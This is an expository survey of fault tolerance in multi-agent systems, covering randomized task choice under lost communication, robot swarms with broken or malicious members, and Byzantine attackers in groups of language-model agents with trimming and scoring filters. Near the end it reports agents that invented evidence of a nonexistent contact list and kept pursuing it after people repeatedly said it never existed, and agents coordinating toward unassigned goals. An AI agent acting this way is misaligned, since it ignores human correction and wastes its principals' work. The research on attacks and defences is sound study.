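A temperature of 2 works well in both conditions because the robots compare different scores in each. A blind robot compares 10 with 9, a difference small enough for randomness to override often. A robot that observes its partner on the better task compares 9 with 0, so it rarely makes the wrong choice.

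More randomness can also do harm. Grimsman and colleagues simulated ten agents, nine of them blind, each with two tasks to choose from. At low temperatures the group earned 11% of the maximum, and this share rose with temperature until it matched the result of purely random choice. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (Seaton and Brown, 2021) reports a similar simulation in which every agent also had three worthless options. As the temperature rose, the group's share increased from 9% to 46%, then fell as the agents chose the worthless options more often.

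### One temperature for both conditions

If communication fails without warning, an operator may not be able to change the agents' rule in time. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, therefore look for a single temperature that works both when all agents can observe one another and when none can. They measure efficiency, the group's long-run expected value as a share of the maximum.

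Their Theorem 3.1 applies to any one problem in which each agent picks a single task. For any loss η that the operator is willing to accept, however small, there are a temperature τ and a positive number δ such that

$$\text{Eff}_\tau(\text{all observe}) \ge 1-\eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Eff}_\tau(\text{all blind}) \ge \delta$$

In the first step of the proof, agents observe one another, and when one switches tasks, its score changes by exactly as much as the group's total *W*. The long-run probability of each combination of choices is then proportional to $e^{W/\tau}$, so at a low enough temperature $\tau$ the agents spend nearly all their time in the best combinations. In the second step, agents cannot observe one another, but any temperature above zero still gives every combination some probability, including the best one, so the expected value is positive.

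Hill and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 100 agents. Agent 1 can do only a central task worth 1. Each of the other 99 can choose between that task, a private one worth 0.75, another worth 0.25, and 25 more worth 0.01 each. They report that at a temperature of 0.107, efficiency falls by 3% in normal operation and rises by 10% when all agents are blind. Their formulas also give the values at other temperatures.

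| Temperature | Efficiency with observation | Efficiency when blind |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 1.3% |
| 0.107 | 97% | 10% |
| 0.24 | 46% | 22% |
| Very high | 7% | 7% |

The 10% gain is therefore a rise from about 1% of the maximum to about 10%. At a temperature of 0.107, about 90 of the 99 blind agents still choose the central task that agent 1 is already doing. A temperature of 0.24 is roughly the best for a blind group, but the group still loses more than three quarters of the possible value, and normal operation loses more than half.

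Compared with no randomness, a temperature of 0.107 lowers performance by 3 percentage points in normal operation and raises it by almost 9 when the agents are blind, so it improves the average only if they are blind more than about a quarter of the time. An operator might accept the loss anyway if a near-total collapse would be much worse than a small, steady loss, as in a search for survivors.

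### No temperature rule works for every problem

Theorem 4.1 shows that no rule the operator uses to choose a temperature for each problem can guarantee the blind group any positive share δ of the maximum, however small.

Hill and colleagues prove this by adding more and more nearly worthless tasks to the 100-agent layout, with a group large enough for the chosen δ. If the temperature stays above some fixed level, the agents eventually choose these tasks most of the time, because there are so many of them. If the temperature falls towards zero, the blind agents crowd onto the central task.

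The paper tests one temperature rule of each kind with 100 agents. The first rule fixes the temperature at the value of the better private task. With a private task worth 0.8, the formulas give a blind efficiency of 19% when each agent has ten nearly worthless tasks and 5% when it has a hundred. The second rule lowers the temperature as the number of tasks grows. With two private tasks worth 0.5 each, blind efficiency falls from about 14% to 4% over the same range.

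The theorem depends on large groups as well as long lists of tasks. In a group of fixed size *n*, blind agents that never randomise still earn at least 1/*n* of the maximum. This makes the second half of Theorem 3.1 weaker than it may appear, because "strictly positive" does not guarantee more than these agents earn. The case for randomising depends on the numbers for a particular problem, and was strong for the two robots but weak for the 100 agents.

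A designer can reduce the danger by giving each agent a short list of worthwhile tasks. Other randomised methods do better when agents cannot hear each other. Hill and colleagues mention algorithms that reach about 63% of the maximum, but these ignore the other agents' choices, so their results do not improve when communication works. Agents that can detect a loss of contact could switch to such a method themselves. The single temperature is most useful when agents cannot detect the loss.

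### A few links instead of randomness

Sometimes it is easier to protect the most important messages. *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* (Collins, Hill and Brown, 2026) starts from an equilibrium in which no two agents share a task and calculates the links needed to maintain it. An agent needs to receive another agent's choice only if it could do that task itself and the task is worth more than its own. The two robots need a single one-way link, through which the robot on the 9-point task learns that its partner has taken the other task. With this link they earn 19 points, compared with at most about 14.26 if they choose randomly and independently.

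Collins and colleagues prove that the agents then have only one equilibrium, and that removing any of these links would destroy it. Their method assumes there are enough tasks for the agents to avoid duplication and that no agent values two tasks equally. The planner must also know the tasks in advance. By the same reasoning, the planner in the 100-agent example would tell the other 99 agents that agent 1 has the central task. They could store this fact before communication fails, but it would mislead them if agent 1 later crashed.

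### Unreliable and false messages

Hill and colleagues compare full observation with no observation and leave partial failures for future work. *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* (2014) finds that randomly dropped links can change the long-run outcome significantly. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (2026) studies messages that arrive with errors. Averaging over repeated transmissions improves coordination, but each extra repetition helps less.

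None of this protects against deception. Suppose one of the two robots is malicious and announces that it has taken the 10-point task, but does no work. The normal robot believes it, takes the other task and earns 9. If the normal robot could not hear the announcement, it would most likely have chosen the 10-point task and earned 10. In a larger group, a malicious agent could claim many valuable tasks at once, and the normal agents would leave them undone. Trimming filters do not help, because tasks cannot be ordered like numbers. The agents would need evidence that a robot is doing the task it claimed, such as a camera image of it at work.

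## What robot swarms show about failure

A swarm is a large group of simple robots that follow local rules and have no leader. It is largely robust when a robot stops working completely, because it has spare robots and no coordinator to lose. Researchers often describe swarms as robust by nature for these reasons, but this can be false when a robot breaks down only partly, and adding more robots may then make the swarm less reliable.

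### Thirty combinations of fault and task

Winfield and Nembrini tested the claim in *Safety in Numbers* (2005) by listing the faults a robot can have and working out how each would affect the swarm. Their robots stay together by radio, each regularly broadcasting its own identity and those of its neighbours. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its other neighbours can still reach the lost one, and turns round if there are too few. Robots that detect a beacon turn back after any lost contact, and this difference in behaviour draws the whole swarm to the beacon, which it then surrounds. A future swarm might contain an oil spill in this way.

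Winfield and Nembrini combined six faults with five swarm behaviours, such as staying together, avoiding obstacles and surrounding a beacon. They assumed that each fault affected less than about 5% of the robots. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one.

A total power failure was the least harmful fault, because the other robots can drive around a dead one. Motor failures caused much more trouble. A robot that cannot move but still has a working radio remains part of the network, so the others try to stay in contact with it, which holds the swarm back. The remaining serious cases came from control failures that leave a robot standing still or turning on the spot.

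Winfield and Nembrini also give a rough formula for the reliability of a swarm of *N* robots:

$$R = (1-p_1)^N - p_6^N$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that a robot's motors are dead and $p_6$ the probability that the robot has failed completely. The formula assumes that one robot with dead motors is enough to stop the swarm, whereas complete failures stop it only if they affect every robot. With $p_1$ = 0.1% and $p_6$ = 10%, a swarm of three robots has a reliability of 99.6% and a swarm of a hundred has 90.5%. Winfield and Nembrini warned against taking the optimum of three literally, since the swarm's behaviours need more robots than that. They still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, and that designers get this tolerance without special effort.

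### Ten robots and a beacon

Winfield reached a less favourable conclusion in a later study with Bjerknes, *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. They disabled robots in a swarm of ten e-pucks (small laboratory robots) that had to travel together to an infrared beacon.

Each robot emits a flashing infrared signal and follows two rules to stay with the group. It turns away from anything too close. If it has not had to turn away for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the centre of the swarm, which it estimates from the flashes it receives.

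Each robot has a sensor that detects whether the beacon's light reaches it, but not the light's direction. The robots in front block the light for those behind. Lit robots stay slightly farther from their neighbours than shaded robots do, and this difference moves the swarm towards the beacon. The experiments showed that the swarm needs at least five robots to do this.

Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of a failed robot. They ran each case ten times.

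| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Failed robot causes no delay (calculated baseline) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors and live signals | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors and live signals | 1,279 seconds, with success in only six of ten runs |

A robot that fails completely emits no flashes, so it does not affect the others' estimates of the centre. If only its motors fail, it keeps flashing, and its neighbours keep turning back towards it. The swarm escapes only if its movement towards the beacon overcomes this effect. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

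The stranded robots were working correctly. They followed a rule that used every signal without checking its accuracy, as did the agents that average a stubborn neighbour's value.

### Why more robots can mean less reliability

Bjerknes and Winfield first calculated the chance that enough robots are still working after a time *t*. If the task needs at least *k* of *N* robots, and a robot works for an average time *T* before it fails, this chance is

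$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} \left(e^{-t/T}\right)^i \left(1-e^{-t/T}\right)^{N-i}$$

The term $e^{-t/T}$ is the probability that one robot still works at time *t*. Bjerknes and Winfield set *T* to eight hours, a figure from an earlier two-year study of 13 robots from three manufacturers. With *N* = 10 and *k* = 5, the formula gives 99.5% after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 and 71% after 300. At 12.4 centimetres a minute, the swarm travels about 12 metres in 100 minutes.

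Large swarms do better in this version because every extra robot is a spare. However, it leaves out the delay that each anchor causes, which grows with the swarm. The swarm's width grows with the square root of *N*, so a larger swarm has further to travel before its last robot gets clear. Its speed is also inversely proportional to the square root of *N*. The time to get clear is therefore proportional to *N*, at 87.9 seconds per robot.

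More robots may fail during this time. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm can escape if no more than a tenth of its robots fail, since ten robots always coped with one anchor but not with two. The swarm's reliability is then the probability that at least 90% of the robots keep working until the rest have got clear. Their formula gives these values:

| Robots | Time to get clear | Reliability if robots last 8 hours on average | Reliability if robots last 24 hours on average |
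|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 97% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 89% | 99% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 51% | 98% |
| 70 | 103 minutes | 3% | 89% |

The expected number of new failures grows with the square of the number of robots, because a larger swarm has more robots that can fail and more time in which they can do so. The number of failures the swarm can tolerate grows only in proportion to its size. If robots last eight hours on average, the two numbers are equal at about 33 robots. Beyond that size, robots in a typical swarm fail faster than the swarm can leave the failed ones behind. If each robot lasts three times as long, a swarm of 70 does as well as a swarm of 20 did before.

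The figures for large swarms are extrapolated from ten robots. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the limit of one tenth may not hold for larger groups, and they assume that the swarm stays round as it grows. They also suspect that their own robots failed more often than once every eight hours. The exact size at which the swarm stops working is therefore uncertain, but the experiment refutes the general claim that a leaderless swarm becomes more reliable as it grows.

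The result applies to tasks that robots can only do as a team. If each robot can work alone, as in collecting litter, a broken one doesn't necessarily delay the rest.

### Finding and leaving a broken robot

Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that each robot needs rules for detecting and responding to faults in its neighbours, something like an immune system. In a doctoral thesis on robots that detect faults in one another, Millard (2016) likewise argues that simply adding robots cannot solve the problem of partial failures.

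Regular signals are one way to detect a failed robot. IRIDIA's *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* describes a method inspired by fireflies, in which robots flash their lights and influence when their neighbours flash. A robot that stops flashing has probably failed. But a robot with dead motors and working lights could keep flashing, so neighbours that relied on this signal would miss the fault that held back the e-pucks.

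They would have to compare the signal with the robot's movement. For example, each robot could stop counting a neighbour in its estimate of the centre if that neighbour had not moved for two minutes. This would keep the failed robot from anchoring the swarm, without any message or vote. The designer would have to choose the time limit carefully, because a healthy robot that is boxed in also stands still, and the swarm might abandon it.

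*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) notes that shutting down or abandoning faulty robots solves the anchoring problem but can leave too few robots for a long mission. Many failures develop gradually as parts wear out, so the paper proposes predicting them. A robot that is slowing down could then leave for repair while it can still move.

### A group that can gather around its dead members

A robot that cannot move does less harm if the group's task is to gather in one place. *A Markov Chain Algorithm for Compression in Self-Organizing Particle Systems* (Cannon, Daymude and colleagues, 2016) gives a rule by which simple agents, called particles, gather into a compact cluster. Each particle occupies one point of a triangular grid and has up to six neighbours. It has no compass, does not know how big the group is, and needs only one bit of memory.

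At random times, each particle carries out these steps:

1. It picks one of the six points next to it at random. If another particle occupies that point, it stays where it is.
2. It counts its current neighbours, *e*, and the neighbours it would have at the new point, *e*′.
3. It checks the surrounding points to make sure that the move would neither split the group nor create a hole in it.
4. If the move passes this check, it moves with probability $\min(1, \lambda^{e'-e})$.

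The designer chooses a bias parameter, λ, that sets how strongly particles prefer to have neighbours. With λ = 4, a particle always accepts a permitted move that keeps or increases its number of neighbours, but accepts a move from three neighbours to one only 1 time in 16. Occasionally accepting moves that lose neighbours lets the group rearrange itself when no single move would improve its shape.

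Once the group has no holes, the number of neighbouring pairs and the length of its perimeter, *p*, determine each other. In the long run, the probability of any particular shape is proportional to

$$\lambda^{-p}$$

Each compact shape is therefore more likely than each spread-out one whenever λ is above 1. Surprisingly, this is not enough to make the group compact, because there are far more spread-out shapes. The number of shapes with perimeter *p* grows at most roughly like $(2+\sqrt{2})^p$, so their combined weight grows at most like

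$$\left(\frac{2+\sqrt{2}}{\lambda}\right)^p$$

If λ is greater than 2 + √2, or about 3.41, this quantity shrinks as the perimeter gets longer. Cannon and colleagues use this to prove that a large group is then almost certain to be compact in the long run, with a perimeter at most a constant multiple of the minimum. They also prove that the group stays spread out if λ is below 2.17. Neither result applies between these two values.

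The paper does not prove a limit on how long gathering takes. In simulations that started with the particles in a line, doubling their number made gathering take about ten times as many steps. A line of 100 particles with λ = 4 gathered over about five million steps.

### What happens when particles stop

Cannon and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that if some particles crash, the others will gather around them. They base this on the rule the particles follow, under which no particle has a special role or waits for a reply from another.

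The argument works well for one crashed particle, but when a second one crashes, the distance between them matters. Suppose 100 particles form a straight line and both end particles crash. The rule never allows the group to split, so all 98 particles in between must stay in place to connect the ends, and no gathering is possible. If the crashed particles are only ten places apart, nine particles are enough to connect them and the rest are free to gather.

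Cannon and colleagues also consider malicious particles. A particle moves by stretching to cover both its old and new points, then contracting into one of them. The researchers suggest that a malicious particle could stretch away from the group and stay stretched, but that the others could still gather around it if there were few such particles. However, under their rule no particle may start a move next to a stretched neighbour, so a malicious particle that stays stretched also freezes any normal particles on the eight points around it.

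### The same rule built from magnets

*Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes* (Li, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) changed the rule so that particles may separate from the group. A particle with *n* neighbours moves to a free point with probability $\lambda^{-n}$, regardless of how many neighbours it would have there. Moving from *n* neighbours to *n*′ is still $\lambda^{n'-n}$ times as likely as moving back, so the long-run preference for neighbouring pairs is the same. Li and colleagues prove that, in a bounded area, a large group gathers if λ is above 5.66 and disperses if it is between 0.98 and 1.02. Two crashed particles at opposite ends can no longer stop the rest from moving, because the group does not have to stay connected.

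The new rule is simple enough for robots without a processor. Li and colleagues built round robots, called BOBbots, that vibrate across the floor on brushes and carry loose magnets around their edges. A robot with more neighbours has more magnets holding it in place, so it is less likely to break away. Stronger magnets have the same effect as a larger λ. In tests, a group of 30 robots stayed dispersed when the magnets had a pull of 5 grams and gathered when the pull was 19 grams.

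The gathered robots could also push a 60-gram box. Over 12 minutes, they typically moved it 7.9 centimetres, compared with 0.9 centimetres for the dispersed group. In simulations, 76 of 100 strongly magnetic groups pushed the box to the edge of the area. The other 24 groups each formed a cluster that never touched it. Temporarily switching off the attraction, so the robots could scatter and regroup, raised the success rate by 15 to 20 percentage points.

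The robots' speeds varied widely, with a mean of 4.8 centimetres a second and a standard deviation of 2.0, and the robots moved in circles instead of along a grid. They still behaved much as the theory predicted, which is good evidence that the rule tolerates imperfect robots. Li and colleagues also say that the group will keep gathering if some robots fail, because the rule has no memory that a fault could corrupt. This is plausible for gathering, but if the cluster has to push something, a failed robot stuck to it by magnets adds weight, and the anchoring problem may return.

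### Sabotage of a group decision

The experiments with e-pucks and BOBbots involved faulty robots but not malicious ones. In *Keep calm and vote on*, Canciani, Talamali and colleagues simulated a swarm of 100 robots that had to find the best of two, four or six sites, with up to 20% of the robots malicious. A robot can judge a site only when it is nearby, and its estimate is imprecise. It tells its neighbours which site it prefers, and normal robots send this message more often for better sites. The swarm has decided when 80% of its robots prefer the same site.

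Canciani and colleagues compared methods that differ in how a robot uses its neighbours' messages and how it responds to disagreement. The robot may consider the site named in one randomly picked message or the site named in most of them. If that site differs from its own choice, the robot may switch at once, or it may first drop its choice and adopt a new one only after a later message. Dropping the choice first, called cross-inhibition, resembles a mechanism that honeybees use to choose a nest, and the rule by which Angluin, Aspnes and Eisenstat's agents go blank before they change sides.

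The malicious robots used one of three attacks:

- Contrarians support whichever site is least popular among their neighbours, which delays the decision.
- Wishy-washy robots change their choice all the time and can prevent the swarm from reaching 80%.
- Zealots keep promoting the same inferior site.

All of them sent a message at every step, so each malicious robot was heard more often than a normal one.

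Taking the majority of the messages worked consistently better than copying one at random, and cross-inhibition worked better than switching at once (direct switching). Canciani and colleagues combined the two better options into a new method, which did best in most cases. Cross-inhibition provides this protection without needing more information or computing power than direct switching.

Another method let a robot change its choice only when three random messages agreed. This made the swarm safer against a few false messages, but when there were more sites or the differences between them were smaller, the swarm often failed to decide even without an attack.

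With most of the methods, five zealots among 100 robots were enough to make the swarm choose a site with 40% of the best site's quality. Swarms using the two majority-based methods resisted the zealots best, which agrees with the earlier calculations for majority votes in random meetings.

Canciani and colleagues then ran 20 preliminary experiments in which 50 Kilobots, small robots made for research on large groups, chose between two sites. They tested the two cross-inhibition methods with no attack and with five contrarians, and the results agreed with the simulations. The experiments support the findings about delay. Zealots, which make the swarm choose wrongly, were tested only in simulation.

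### Keeping records of other robots

None of these methods identifies the malicious robots. Chen and Ng (2021) explain why this is difficult in *Securing emergent behaviour in swarm robotics*. Encryption and signatures can keep outsiders out of the swarm, but a captured robot already has valid keys. Its neighbours cannot easily recognise it by its behaviour either, because useful swarm behaviour often looks erratic in a single robot. Strict policing might therefore exclude healthy robots.

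Chen and Ng propose that robots keep signed records of their meetings and exchange recent histories each time they meet. A robot is suspect if its history contradicts those of other robots, or if no other robot has met it for several time intervals, since an attacker may have removed it to tamper with it. Chen and Ng model the meetings as random networks and find that this method identifies rogue robots with high probability if there are few of them.

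The scheme works without a coordinator during the mission, but it needs a trusted one beforehand to install keys and certificates and set the clocks. It also checks a robot's account of its meetings but not its opinions, so a zealot that an attacker reprogrammed quickly and that reported every meeting correctly could keep promoting a bad site.

With a shared ledger, every robot keeps a copy of the same record. Canciani and colleagues cite work by Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018) that uses one such ledger, a blockchain, to manage Byzantine robots in a group decision. Once the robots agree on the ledger's contents, a Byzantine robot can't send conflicting messages without leaving evidence. It can still show every robot the same false vote, so the robots also need a rule for judging the entries.

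The ledger takes up memory and radio time. If each of 100 robots adds one 100-byte entry per minute, every robot has to receive and store 10,000 bytes a minute, or 14.4 megabytes a day, before counting signatures or repeated messages. With 1,000 robots, each would store ten times as much. Robots out of radio range may also hold an outdated copy when they need to act.

### Avoiding a robot that will not give way

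When two robots are about to collide, there is no time for votes or records. Suppose they approach head-on, each at 1 metre per second, and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared. A robot with speed *v* and braking rate *a* needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, which is 0.5 metres here. If both brake, a gap of 1 metre is just enough. If one robot never brakes, no gap is large enough for the other to be safe by stopping, because the first will reach it sooner or later. The second robot has to move out of the way.

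Many collision-avoidance controllers assume that neighbours cooperate. For example, Sinhmar and colleagues' guarantee covers only robots that follow their controller's rule, so it does not cover a robot that deliberately accelerates towards the others.

A robot can protect itself with a safety constraint, a condition that overrides its normal controller whenever an action would make a collision unavoidable. To allow for a hostile neighbour, the constraint must cover everything that neighbour is physically able to do. Suppose the neighbour's top speed is *V* and the robot can retreat at least as fast. The robot then needs a gap of at least

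$$D = \frac{(v+V)^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is its own speed towards the neighbour. As long as the gap is larger than *D*, the robot may drive as it likes. When the gap shrinks to *D*, the robot must accelerate backwards at the full rate *a*.

The gap can never shrink faster than *v* + *V*. While the robot accelerates backwards, *v* falls at the rate *a*, so *D* shrinks at exactly *v* + *V*. The gap therefore cannot drop below *D* before the robot is retreating as fast as its neighbour can follow, when *v* equals −*V* and *D* is zero. Control engineers call the gap minus *D* a control barrier function, and the controller is designed to keep it from becoming negative.

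In the example, *D* is 2 metres, twice the gap that two cooperative robots need. Like an agent with a trimming filter, the robot does not have to determine whether its neighbour is hostile, broken or normal, because it always allows for the worst case.

A robot that treats every neighbour as a possible attacker needs more space. Even when standing still, it must stay at least half a metre from every other robot so that it has room to accelerate away if one drives at it. A fleet following this rule cannot park tightly or pass through a narrow doorway side by side.

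The guarantee also requires enough free space behind the robot. In a corridor, an attacker that follows at 1 metre per second can force a robot back 10 metres to a wall in about ten seconds. Two attackers can trap it between them, and a robot that retreats from one neighbour may back into another. On an open floor, the robot could dodge to the side, but this may not work if the attacker steers after it.

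A malicious robot can exploit the constraint without touching the other robots. By repeatedly driving at them, it can force them to retreat and keep them from their work until its battery runs out.

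## Groups of language-model agents with faulty members

A warehouse robot applies the same formula in every round, and the guarantees for trimming filters depend on this. A language-model agent reads and writes text, and it can respond differently to the same input. The designer can instruct it to move towards the other agents' proposals but cannot prove that it will, so only experiments can establish how much protection the filters still provide.

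### Agreement on a number without attackers

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested agents on a very simple task. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, it sends all the others a number with a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. A run ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds if all normal agents hold the same number at the end and at least one of them started with that number.

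The agents ran on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Without any attackers, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B. Groups of 4 succeeded more often (46.6%) than groups of 16 (33.3%).

Every agent receives every number, so the agents could agree after one round if they all followed a fixed rule, such as adopting the lowest number. The prompt instead instructed each agent to look at what most agents were proposing and to help the group agree. In the first round there is often no most common number, and the agents have no shared rule for choosing one.

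The larger model also did worse when the prompt warned that Byzantine agents might exist, even though every agent was normal. Its success rate fell from 75.4% of runs without the warning to 59.1% with it, and agreement took about twice as long.

### One attacker stalls the group

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to eight normal agents that ran on the larger model. They call the attackers Byzantine, but each attacker had to send everyone the same message, which makes it malicious in the narrower sense. A single attacker made the success rate collapse. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and the normal agents rarely settled on a forbidden number, so the attackers mainly harmed progress.

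The voting rule explains some of these failures. With four attackers there are 12 agents, and stopping takes eight votes. If the attackers never vote to stop, all eight normal agents must do so, and one hesitant agent can block the decision. With one attacker, stopping takes six of nine votes, so the decision can pass even if two normal agents hesitate.

The prompt may have contributed too. It told agents that they must all propose the same number to win, although only the normal agents actually had to agree. An agent that took this rule literally would never vote to stop while an attacker disagreed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that loosely instructed agents are fragile, but weaker evidence of how they would behave under a precise rule.

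### A trimming filter in front of the model

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, added such a rule. Their 15 normal agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and again had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent received only the proposals from the previous round. Some attackers pushed towards 0 and others towards 50, to split the group.

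The filter is an ordinary program that removes *f* numbers from each end of the list before the rest go into the prompt. The model then proposes the agent's next number.

Anand and Pappas repeated the test at three temperatures. Temperature sets the randomness of a language model's word choice, much as it sets the randomness of task choice in log-linear learning. Each figure in the table is the share of ten runs that ended in agreement.

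| Temperature | No attackers, no filter | Two attackers, no filter | Two attackers, filter | Four attackers, no filter | Four attackers, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten runs leave a wide margin of error. Without the filter, and with two attackers at a temperature of 0.5, agreement was 10% in one batch and 30% in another. The difference between zero successes in ten runs and ten in ten is still too large to attribute to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0 to 28% and 72 to 100%, do not overlap. With the filter, agreement was also nearly 100% in a larger test of 30 runs per setting at a temperature of 0.5.

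Without the filter, groups with six or nine attackers almost never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

### When the designer sets *f* too high

In those tests, *f* equalled the true number of attackers, which a designer would rarely know. Anand and Pappas therefore fixed *f* at 6 and used zero, two or four attackers. The filtered groups agreed in all ten runs at each setting, while groups without the filter agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs respectively.

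The filter helped even when there were no faulty agents. With 15 normal agents, it deletes 12 numbers and leaves each agent with only two or three from the middle of the list. All agents then use nearly the same few numbers, so they have little to disagree about. Overestimating *f* is much safer when every agent receives messages from all the others. In the aisle, no robot had more than four neighbours, so setting *f* too high stopped every robot from moving.

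The filter added little in a partly connected network that met the filter's theoretical condition for up to four attackers, because the agents there usually agreed without it. Anand and Pappas suggest that this network was already robust enough, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Unfiltered agents did badly in the fully connected network, which is at least as robust as any other of its size. Agents with fewer neighbours may also have received fewer false numbers, but the experiment did not isolate this effect.

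### What the filter leaves to the model

The attackers in these tests were easy to filter because they pushed towards the ends of the scale, where trimming removes numbers first, and their prompt did not mention the filter. This also explains why the filter kept working with more than seven attackers, the theoretical limit for 15 normal agents. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed inside the normal range could get past the filter.

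The damage that attacker could do depends on the step after the filter. If the agents averaged the remaining numbers, the earlier theorem would still guarantee that they converge, although the attacker could influence which value they converge to. But a language model may propose a number outside the range of those it was shown, so neither the proof of safety nor the proof of convergence applies. A designer could restore the safety guarantee by having the program reject any proposal outside that range.

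Anand and Pappas also counted agreement on any number as a success, even a number outside the normal agents' starting range. Their results therefore support the filter as an aid to progress but do not test the safety condition. Both experiments used small models. The larger of the two Qwen models succeeded about four times as often as the smaller, so today's strongest models may agree much more reliably.

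### Scoring answers that cannot be sorted

Most tasks given to language-model agents do not produce values that a trimming filter can sort. The filter could sort the answers to a maths problem, but the largest answer is no more suspicious than the others.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, replace the sorting of numbers with a sorting of scores. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent first answers the question alone and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. It then repeats four steps:

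1. It sends its answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It works through the question itself and scores each neighbour's answer.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the *f* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than *f*.
4. It reconsiders its answer in the light of those that remain, and may keep it.

If an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, then with *f* = 3 it discards the three lowest-scoring answers. The filter for numbers removes values from both ends of the list, but this one removes answers only from the bottom, since a high score is no reason for suspicion.

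The receiver has to do the scoring because an attacker can lie about its own confidence. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relies on the confidence each sender reports. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups of seven agents. Most groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that always claimed a confidence of 1. In the HMMT-25 test, a set of competition maths problems, the group had four strong agents and three attackers. The table gives the strong agents' accuracy before and after six rounds in a fully connected network.

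| Test | Strong agents' model | Sender's confidence | Receiver's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 everyday-knowledge questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Relying on the sender's word caused severe damage in every test. Scoring by the receiver prevented most of it, but did not always make the discussion worthwhile. On HMMT-25, the four strong agents had every answer right before they exchanged any messages, so a majority vote among the seven would have been perfect. The discussion lowered their accuracy to 93%. On MATH-500, discussion raised the strong agents' accuracy by 4 percentage points and the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55%.

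The method also needs more computation. Each agent calls its language model once at the start and twice per round, so seven agents need 91 calls for six rounds, compared with seven if each agent answers separately.

### What the scores can guarantee

Lee and colleagues require an (*f* + 1)-robust network, so that every agent still has at least one answer to consider after discarding *f* answers. This requirement also prevents the discards from splitting the group into parts that no longer influence each other. Lee and colleagues also prove that any answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent.

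This second guarantee holds only when the scoring agent is itself reliable. Suppose a weak agent scores its own wrong answer at 0.3, an attacker's answer at 0.4 and every reliable agent's answer at 0.8. No answer scores below 0.3, so the weak agent discards nothing and keeps the attacker's answer. The refining step may still lead it to one of the better answers, but the filter has not helped.

The guarantee also applies to the scores agents give answers, not to whether those answers are correct. An overconfident agent may score its own mistake 0.9 and a neighbour's correct answer 0.2, and so discard the correct one. Lee and colleagues name this as a main way the method can fail. Their attacker was not a demanding test of the scoring, because it sent answers that a weak model had given to unrelated questions. A carefully argued wrong answer to the right question would be a harder test. The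 experiments also covered only groups of seven or nine agents that gave short answers and used no tools.

### How one false claim spreads

When agents divide up a project, they build on one another's statements and often have no reason to compare alternatives. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The others took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they all dropped their work to recover it. They continued even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

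A group without a leader can thus keep pursuing a goal that nobody set. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident coordinated without being assigned to, so a leaderless group can also persist in goals that are unwanted.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim spreads in much the same way as others model an epidemic. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. Each neighbour that relies on it passes it on with probability β per round, and an agent that relies on it drops it with probability δ. Then

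$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j\in N_i}\big(1-\beta s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term covers agents that keep the claim. In the second term, the product is the chance that no neighbour passes the claim on, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one does.

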